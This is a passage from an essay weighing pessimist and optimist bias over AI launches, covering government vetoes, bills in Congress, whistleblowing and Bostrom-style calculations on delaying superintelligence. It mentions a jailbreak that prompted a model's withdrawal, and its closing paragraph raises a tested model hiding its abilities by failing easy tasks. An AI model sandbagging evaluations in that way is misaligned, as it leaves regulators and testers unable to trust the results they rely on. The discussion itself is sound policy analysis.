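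It isn't clear that this veto-holder is a pessimist in the relevant sense. The order was based on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Lawfare, the government held that the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon, while Anthropic held that it exposed a few minor flaws which other public models could also find. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had worked in the administration, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Neither motive has much to do with fear of extinction, and President Trump has since called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Evidence that worried people select themselves into AI safety is therefore little help in predicting how his administration will use its veto.

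But warnings can reach people who have the power to block. The process that produced the June executive order began when Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. To stop a launch, an adviser needs to persuade only one regulator, rather than all five builders. If Anthropic had exaggerated, its pessimism could have kept a useful model from the public, even though Anthropic had no power to regulate anyone.

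The rules for using the veto are also unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. In October the administration still hadn't published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. A company can't easily correct for a regulator's bias if it doesn't know what the regulator is looking for.

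American vetoes also have limited reach. National laws can shift the unilateralist's curse from individual builders to countries, as Bostrom and colleagues warn, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is most likely to allow it. If a government completely blocked four of the five optimistic builders but the fifth worked abroad, the harmful project would still go ahead 31% of the time.

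### Bills that would create new vetoes

Congress is considering three bills that would give the government a firmer legal basis for blocking AI models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government stop dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least strict and would set no binding federal safety standards.

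The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally, so the veto would start before release. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained abilities. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halt orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

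Pessimist selection could matter much more under these bills than it does now. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations to check models, and the people best qualified to do this include many safety workers. They would still be advisers, though influential ones, if they only reported their findings and an official made the decision. But if a failed test automatically kept a model off the market, they would hold a veto, and it would be fair to ask whether the worries they had before taking the job led them to set the pass mark too high.

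### Going public

Any employee, even one with neither a vote nor a veto, can warn the public, so the unilateralist's curse applies to warnings too. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly concluding that disaster was close and saying so publicly, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one would do it. A warning from a builder whom an outsider chose in advance is strong evidence, but it is much weaker if it comes from whichever of 5,300 people happened to be most alarmed. The number of colleagues who agree therefore matters a great deal.

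Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon's resignation and rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. A few weeks later David Robinson, who had led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, also quit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson argued in The Atlantic for running AI laboratories like nuclear plants.

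Neither resignation could stop a company from training a model except by persuading someone else, and some people are trying to use them that way. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (ARI, 2026) cited whistleblowers' accounts as one reason to give the government binding powers over AI. If such a law passes, one worried employee will have helped to create a veto, but only after many other people have had a chance to object, as Coxon's critics did within days.

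Some disclosures leave no such chance. In 1979 The Progressive, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because its staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism at the time. An employee who leaked a dangerous AI model to prove that it was dangerous would be doing something similar, and would be acting like an overconfident builder even if they were pessimistic about AI.

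Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks people in these situations to hold back enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They admit that, under this principle, Daniel Ellsberg seems to have been wrong to leak the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, since most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. They answer that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote, including members of the public who would have wanted to know. A worried employee at an AI company could likewise imagine a vote that includes people other than her colleagues, who own shares in the company. But she has to guess how outsiders would vote on information they haven't seen, and she may well guess that they would agree with her.

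### Allowing for being the decisive one

The agents in the model rather foolishly ignore what other people's restraint might mean. An agent's decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead. In that case everyone else has looked at the project and declined, which is a reason to think she has overrated it, so a sensible agent would demand a higher estimate before acting. If projects' true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each agent should act only on estimates above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four.

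With four agents, this rule cuts the chance of launching the harmful project from 50% to 9%. It works less well if the agents don't know they are optimists. If all four share the upward shift of 0.5 and don't account for it, they launch the project 24% of the time.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies the game theory of jury verdicts to the problem and shows why caution is harder to get right than it looks. Suppose five scientists must each decide whether to publish a discovery that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. One of them has a favourable impression. If the others would all publish on a favourable impression and none has, their four impressions must be unfavourable. The chance that publishing is beneficial is then under 4%, so she should stay silent.

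But the others can reason in the same way. If they would stay silent whatever they thought, she learns nothing from their silence, so she should trust her own impression and publish. The only stable solution in which all the scientists follow the same rule is for each one with a favourable impression to decide at random, publishing about 43% of the time. A harmful discovery is then also published about 43% of the time, compared with 76% if everyone follows their own impression and 10% under a majority vote. As the number of scientists grows, this risk levels off at about 42% instead of approaching certainty.

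So the reply is correct that careful reasoning weakens the curse, but a vote weakens it much more. People may manage some of this reasoning in practice. The essay cites experiments in which individual jurors allowed for their vote being decisive, and a study of federal auctions in which companies bid quite rationally.

AI companies seem less likely to benefit from asking why others have held back, because they seldom think they are the only one going ahead. A builder who expects four rivals to release similar AI systems doesn't see any restraint to explain. In the theoretical model, whether she joined them wouldn't change the outcome, so she would have no reason to care. In reality, the first company gains customers and influence, so the belief that others will act anyway encourages her to hurry.

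### Rivals and mixed motives

The agents in the model are also purely altruistic, an assumption few people would make about an AI company or a government. According to the working paper, self-interested agents can also go wrong because their interests may differ from the common good or because they may misjudge what would benefit them. Competition makes the first problem worse. Suppose each of ten companies adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each company can reason that staying out would only lower the risk from ten points to nine, and weigh only that one point against all the profit from taking part. Yet all ten might prefer that none of them took the gamble.

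Fear of rivals can mislead altruists too. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might start an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. AI builders who hurry because they distrust their rivals could be making the same mistake, out of pessimism about those rivals.

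One objection is that builders would suffer from a catastrophe too, so self-interest should already make them careful. If they felt trapped in a race, we would expect them to lobby for rules that slowed everybody down. By late 2026 some were at least asking for such rules. Sam Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Dario Amodei wrote in favour of pacing it. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made dangerous releases harder to prevent than they already were. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still prefer rules that restrict it little.

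People with a veto also have mixed motives. A politician who blocks a model can take credit for protecting the public, while patients who would have benefited from it may never find out. The Center for American Progress also worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor his family had invested in. Such a veto might do harm even if the president judged AI risk accurately.

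### How vetoes accumulate

Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. A company might therefore need approval from a federal regulator and from any state that created its own licensing system. Three unbiased regulators who each had a veto would block the useful project 40% of the time, compared with 16% for one, but they would almost never let the harmful project through. If all three were pessimists, they would block the useful project 67% of the time.

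The actual increase would probably be smaller, because regulators could share test results and would tend to make the same mistakes, as builders do. A veto is also easier to reverse than some launches. The June order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic could withdraw its models only because they ran on computers it controlled. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But an official who can always ask for one more test can delay a useful model for years without formally refusing it.

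A right of appeal would reduce the power of a single pessimist. The Center for American Progress wants judges, and perhaps Congress, to be able to overturn a decision to restrict a model. If an unbiased judge independently reassessed every project that the pessimistic regulator blocked, the useful project would be stopped 5% of the time instead of 31%, but the harmful one would go ahead 18% of the time instead of 6%.

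## Who bears the losses when each side is wrong

In the examples with builders and regulators, launching a harmful project did as much damage as blocking a useful one. With real AI, one mistake could be much worse than the other. According to the moral version of the symmetry objection, safety workers can't reproach builders, because both groups chose work that suited their beliefs. But people whose mistakes would do more harm have a stronger duty to avoid them, so two equally biased groups might not deserve equal blame.

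### Gambling with other people's lives

Whichever side is wrong, most of the losses fall on people outside both groups. A builder who underrates the danger could kill people who never agreed to the risk. A safety worker who overrates it could persuade governments to delay AI that would have found new medicines, and people would die waiting for them. Poor countries would also wait longer for any income AI would have brought them.

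Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to make people worry about AI, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a detailed case against long delays. He points out that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. Other writers have compared building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery on a patient with an otherwise fatal illness, because everyone now alive will eventually die of something.

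Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want AI sooner, because they have less to lose and many of them can't wait. A healthy 30-year-old safety researcher can support a ten-year delay and expect to live through it, but an 85-year-old probably can't. Bostrom worries that AI could be delayed endlessly if the people who control it are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry. They may put it off for decades, and by then their successors will have their own reasons to wait. But the young researcher may have elderly parents and want AI to arrive in time for them.

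### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose that 60 million people die each year and that powerful AI could prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 30 million lives. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that the delay would lower the chance of one by *r*, because safety researchers would have longer to work. Then:

expected net lives saved by the delay = 8 billion × *r* − 30 million

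The delay saves as many lives on average as it loses when *r* is 0.375%. If *r* is really 1%, the delay would save 80 million lives on average and lose 30 million, so optimists who refuse it cause an expected net loss of 50 million. If *r* is really 0.1%, it would save only 8 million and still lose 30 million, so pessimists who impose it cause an expected net loss of 22 million. The pessimists' mistake is still serious, though the optimists' is more than twice as bad.

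A person's *r* depends on both their risk estimate and how much they think safety research can achieve. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks a year's research would remove a twentieth of it gets an *r* of 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and has the same opinion of the research gets 0.1%. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts surveys puts the risk at 5% and, with that opinion of the research, would get 0.25%, which is too little to justify the delay. A very worried person who thinks safety research achieves nothing has no reason to want a year's delay for more research, though she might want nobody ever to build the technology.

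The example also shows why mistaken refusals can be so expensive. Suppose that *r* is ten times the break-even figure, or 3.75%. Refusing the delay then loses 270 million lives. If *r* is a tenth of the break-even figure, imposing the delay loses 27 million. A useless year costs at most 30 million lives, whereas a refusal could in principle cost billions. (The comparison depends on measuring the errors as ratios. If *r* is the same number of percentage points above break-even in one case and below it in the other, the losses are equal.)

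Smaller risk reductions can reverse the comparison. If the optimists refuse the delay when *r* is really 0.5%, they lose 10 million lives, less than half of what the pessimists lose by imposing it when *r* is 0.1%. A mistaken delay can also last more than a year. And *r* could be negative, because a delay might make AI more dangerous. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen, such as development moving to less scrupulous companies or to the military, or computers improving during the pause so that AI advances explosively afterwards. If a year's delay raised the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, it would cause an expected 40 million deaths on top of the original 30 million.

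### Future generations and much longer lives

So far in this example, we have counted only people alive now and assumed that AI would prevent half of all deaths. The table shows the results of changing either assumption.

| Assumption | Break-even *r* | Optimists refuse the delay when *r* is 1% | Pessimists impose the delay when *r* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.375% | 50 million lives lost | 22 million lives lost |
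| A catastrophe also prevents 80 billion future lives | 0.034% | 850 million lives lost | 58 million lives saved |
| AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year | 0.75% | 20 million lives lost | 52 million lives lost |

If we count future generations, the optimists' mistake becomes 17 times as harmful, and the pessimists' apparent mistake becomes the right decision. But counting them also increases the harm from a delay that raises the risk. An increase of even 0.1 percentage points would mean an expected loss of 88 million lives, most of them in the future, in addition to the 30 million.

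The number of people who might live in the future is also not evidence that AI is dangerous. Longtermists, who consider influencing the distant future a key moral priority, often name AI as the greatest threat to humanity's survival this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about the arguments for this threat also weaken the case for longtermism and strengthen the case for spending money on problems such as poverty and global health. Someone who appeals to future generations to justify delaying AI therefore still needs a good argument that the delay would protect them.

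The last row of the table favours speed, because AI that stopped ageing could prevent nearly all deaths. It would also remove an argument for delay that is based on years of life lost. The people who die in a given year are mostly old, and an ordinary cure might give them another ten years, while a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. Measured this way, the delay in the original example would lose 300 million years of life and a catastrophe would lose 320 billion, so the break-even *r* would fall to about 0.09%. But if AI stopped ageing, an 80-year-old would have as many years ahead of her as a child.

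Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes an enormous gain of this kind. The average person has about 40 years left, but could expect about 1,400 if they had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their life. If launching AI kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. At these limits, life expectancy would be the same with AI as without it, but Bostrom isn't recommending that anyone accept such risks. The calculation compares launching AI immediately with never launching it, but most people who want a delay want AI later rather than never.

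He therefore works out the best time to launch. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *s* the rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before AI and *m*₁ the much lower rate afterwards. For existing people who want as many years of life as possible, the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *s*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is negative, they should launch at once. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%.

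But Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1 in 40, to match the 40 years that the average person has left. At that rate, 200 million of the 8 billion people alive would die next year, more than three times the real number. Most of those deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old, so the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With the present death rate of about 0.75%, the 20% risk would justify waiting about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as people aged during the wait, but the answer is clearly closer to a decade than to eight months.

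In his more elaborate calculations, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Pausing at that point for months or a few years often comes out best. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the example's terms, *r* would probably be larger for a year's delay just before launch than for a year's delay now.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calling its support for faster development abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so not everyone who is getting older wants faster development. Another critic, in the online discussion of the paper, expected people to quote it in favour of speed, even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't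 defend concern for existing people's lifespans as the whole of ethics, but that it might be one part of a more complicated view. In his preface to the online version, he also says that an overall verdict would have to include other important factors, such as the interests of future generations.

### Losses nobody can undo

A government that delays AI by mistake can change its mind later, but extinction is permanent. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A delay preserves such an option, because people can still launch AI next year if it looks safe.

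A man who dies of cancer while AI is delayed doesn't come back either. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, grants that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time only moves forwards. He distinguishes losses that close off future choices from losses of something irreplaceable. Extinction is irreversible in both senses. But each patient who dies is also irreplaceable to the people who loved him, and his death ends all his choices, even though the delay keeps humanity's open.

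Irreversibility therefore supports delay mainly when people would use the extra time to learn something. Bostrom models this with hypothetical safety tests. A system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% chance passes eight times out of ten, so a few tests can't reliably tell them apart. The tests are better at exposing systems that would almost certainly be disastrous. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results. A delay in which nobody ran useful tests, or everybody ignored the results, would lead to just as many deaths without teaching anybody anything.

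A temporary delay could also become an indefinite ban. For people alive today, this would be as final as never inventing the technology, but their grandchildren could still lift the ban. That makes the two mistakes different for humanity, but it doesn't help the people who die in the meantime.

### Risks nobody agreed to

In *Risk* (2013), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks when people may expose others to a risk and whether consent makes it acceptable. He thinks everyone has a prima facie right not to have others put them at risk, though strong enough reasons can override it. On this view, someone can't justify imposing a risk just by showing that total benefits exceed total harms. It also matters who would get the benefits and who would suffer the harms.

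Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a surgeon normally operates on someone who has agreed. A company that launches superintelligence would be operating on everyone at once. Suppose success would leave each person with 100 years to live, and the alternative is never to build it. A woman with 5 years left would gain years on average if the risk of death were below 95%, but a man with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 40%. At a risk of 50%, she could sensibly accept the operation and he could sensibly refuse it, but they can't make separate choices.

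Defenders of builders can answer that a strict right not to be put at risk would forbid almost everything. Every driver, for example, slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy therefore accepts that people may impose some risks without consent but need it for others, and that they sometimes owe compensation to those they harm. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep the right without forbidding ordinary activities like driving: counting only risks above some threshold as violations, or allowing infringements as long as people pay for the harm. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and suggests that the objection seems fatal unless someone can explain where the threshold should be.

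Compensation can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A threshold below which people may impose a risk on others without their consent is more promising. Hardly anyone would let a driver take a 1% chance of killing a particular stranger to get home sooner, so a 1% chance of killing everyone is presumably above any sensible threshold. But a builder who puts the risk at one in a billion could say it is below the threshold, and the argument about consent would again become an argument about the size of the risk.

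Hansson tries to solve this problem by asking whether a risk belongs to a fair system that also benefits the people exposed to it. Road traffic, for example, also benefits pedestrians, since most of them travel by car or bus on other days and all of them buy food that came by lorry. AI might pass this test if everyone were likely to share in its benefits, but a promise that the benefits will eventually spread wouldn't be enough. Patients could also complain that nobody asked them about the delay. That complaint is fair against a government that forbids other people to build AI, but not against a researcher who declines to build it, since she doesn't need anyone's permission to do something else.

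### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. It isn't wrong to keep both your kidneys, even if a stranger dies for lack of one, but it would be terrible to take a kidney from somebody else by force. Similarly, a builder whose AI kills people has caused their deaths, while a researcher who refuses to help with a cure has only failed to prevent some deaths.

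This defence works much less well for a researcher who persuades the government to stop everyone else. A man who parks his car across the road so that an ambulance can't get through has done more than fail to help the patient inside. He could defend himself if the ambulance's brakes had failed and it was heading for a crowd. If he was wrong about the brakes, we would ask how good his reasons were and whether he had checked. It seems fair to ask the same questions of a builder who was wrong to think his AI was safe.

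If we count a death that AI causes as twice as bad as one it would have prevented, the break-even *r* falls from 0.375% to about 0.19%. The optimists' mistake at an *r* of 1% is then as bad as failing to prevent 130 million deaths, and the pessimists' mistake at 0.1% is as bad as failing to prevent 14 million. But nobody knows whether two is the right multiplier, and someone who thinks blocking a cure is as bad as killing would set it at one.

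The feeling that delay is harmless may also come partly from bias. Sunstein (2003) explains in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that people dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. They therefore notice what a new technology might take from them and tend to overlook what they would miss without it. They also tend to think of nature as benign, although ageing and most diseases are natural.

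Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires strict regulation of anything that might be dangerous, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A regulator who followed it consistently would have to restrict nuclear power because of possible accidents, and also the coal plants that might replace it because of pollution and global warming. The principle would likewise forbid both launching AI and a delay that led to 30 million deaths. Sunstein concludes that it gives no guidance.

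He does not object to weaker versions, which say only that governments needn't be certain of a danger before they act. He notes that most people would rather lose $20 for sure than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses slightly less on average. People who felt the same way about lives might accept 30 million certain deaths to avoid a 0.37% chance of 8 billion deaths. That would be a reason to delay AI when *r* is slightly below the break-even figure, but not when it is far below.

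### Private profits and a shared danger

Builders may get rich if a launch goes well, and they will die with everybody else if it goes very badly. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might get a disproportionate share of the profits and glory, but he leaves this out of his calculations.

Fear of dying does little to restrain a selfish builder, because he counts only his own life among the eight billion at stake. Suppose he would accept an extra 1% chance of dying for $1 million, as some people take dangerous jobs for high pay. If launching a year early adds 1% to the chance of catastrophe and $2 million to his wealth, he will think it worthwhile, though on average it would kill 80 million people and save 30 million. These sums may be realistic, given how much unearned stock Anthropic's employees had when the company listed its shares.

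Even without the money, self-interest may not make people careful enough. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even larger risks. They don't count future generations, and they may expect to die within a few decades unless AI saves them. Binder worried that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, presumably because selfish builders could use the extra safety as a reason to hurry.

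However, a risk isn't wrong just because someone profits from it. Surgeons charge for operations, and patients are usually glad to have had them. If *r* is 0.1%, a builder who refuses the delay out of greed has still made the better decision for people now alive. His private gain does give outsiders a reason to check his judgement, and it can make the arrangement unfair to those who share the danger but not the profits. A government could make it fairer by taxing the profits and spending the revenue on everyone, but this wouldn't make the AI safer. Safety workers can also gain from their mistakes, through grants and reputation.

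### Being careful without being convinced

If building dangerous AI would do more harm than delaying safe AI, that can be a good reason to delay, but it isn't evidence that the pessimists are right about the danger. A dam is no more likely to fail because a town lies below it, though engineers should inspect it more carefully.

In the original example, suppose an outsider thinks that *r* is either 1%, as the pessimists believe, or 0.1%, as the optimists believe. Refusing the delay loses 50 million lives if the pessimists are right, and imposing it loses 22 million if the optimists are right. She should favour the delay if she gives the pessimists more than about a 31% chance of being right (22 ÷ (50 + 22)). If she gives them 40%, she should vote for the delay even though she thinks they are probably wrong.

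The same reasoning can favour going ahead. If AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, the two losses are 20 million and 52 million, and she should favour the delay only if she gives the pessimists more than about a 72% chance of being right. If she gives them 60%, she should vote to go ahead even though she thinks they are probably right.

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about when scientists should consider the harm a mistake could do. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this harm affects which hypotheses scientists accept. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how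 sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Rudner's argument is a reason to demand very good evidence before accepting that an AI system is safe, but not a reason to accept that it is dangerous. Similarly, a pharmacist may hold off certifying a drug because she doesn't know whether it is poisonous.

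Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses, because different people will use the same hypothesis for different purposes. A batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus could be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children. A scientist who declared it safe or unsafe would mislead either the doctor or the vet. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to tell both of them the probability that it contained live virus and let each decide what to do.

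If safety workers followed this advice, they would state the risk as they saw it and leave the caution to whoever made the decision. Otherwise people may count the caution twice. Suppose a safety worker thinks the risk is 5% but says 10% to be on the safe side. If a year's research removes a twentieth of the risk, the regulator will think *r* is 0.5% when it is 0.25%. She has already allowed for the 8 billion lives at stake, so she will impose a delay that loses a net 10 million lives. A builder who thinks the risk is 10% but says 5%, to avoid a panic, would cause an equal loss in the other direction.

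Some people would rather ignore the probabilities and guard against the worst case, a rule known as minimax. Jeffrey calls it extreme pessimism because anyone who always follows it behaves as if nature were out to get them. He accepts that extreme caution may sometimes be wise, but says nobody has explained when. In the original example, an outsider avoiding the largest possible loss would choose the delay even if the pessimists had only one chance in a thousand of being right. But if AI would prevent all 60 million deaths, she would go ahead even if the optimists had only one chance in a thousand.

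Keeping caution out of the numbers is harder than Jeffrey suggests, because scientists must make judgements long before they reach a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes an experiment on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rats' livers three times, and at the middle dose they found tumours in 20, 27 and then 9 of the 50 rats. The third time, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting every doubtful case as a tumour may lead governments to regulate dioxin too strictly, which is expensive for industry, while counting none may lead them to regulate it too weakly, which endangers public health.

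Douglas thinks scientists should consider these consequences when they decide doubtful cases, because the officials who use the results never see the slides and can't consider the consequences for them. But she agrees that values have no direct place in arguments about what is true. Someone who wants dioxin to be harmless should not treat that wish as evidence. She also supports hiding from scientists, where possible, which animals received the chemical, so that they don't see what they want to see.

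AI testers have doubtful cases as well. A model that fails an easy task may be confused, or it may be hiding what it can do. A builder who always assumed confusion and a safety worker who always assumed deceit would report very different results from the same test. If they listed the doubtful cases separately, a regulator could see how much of the reported danger depended on the testers' caution before deciding how much caution to add herself.
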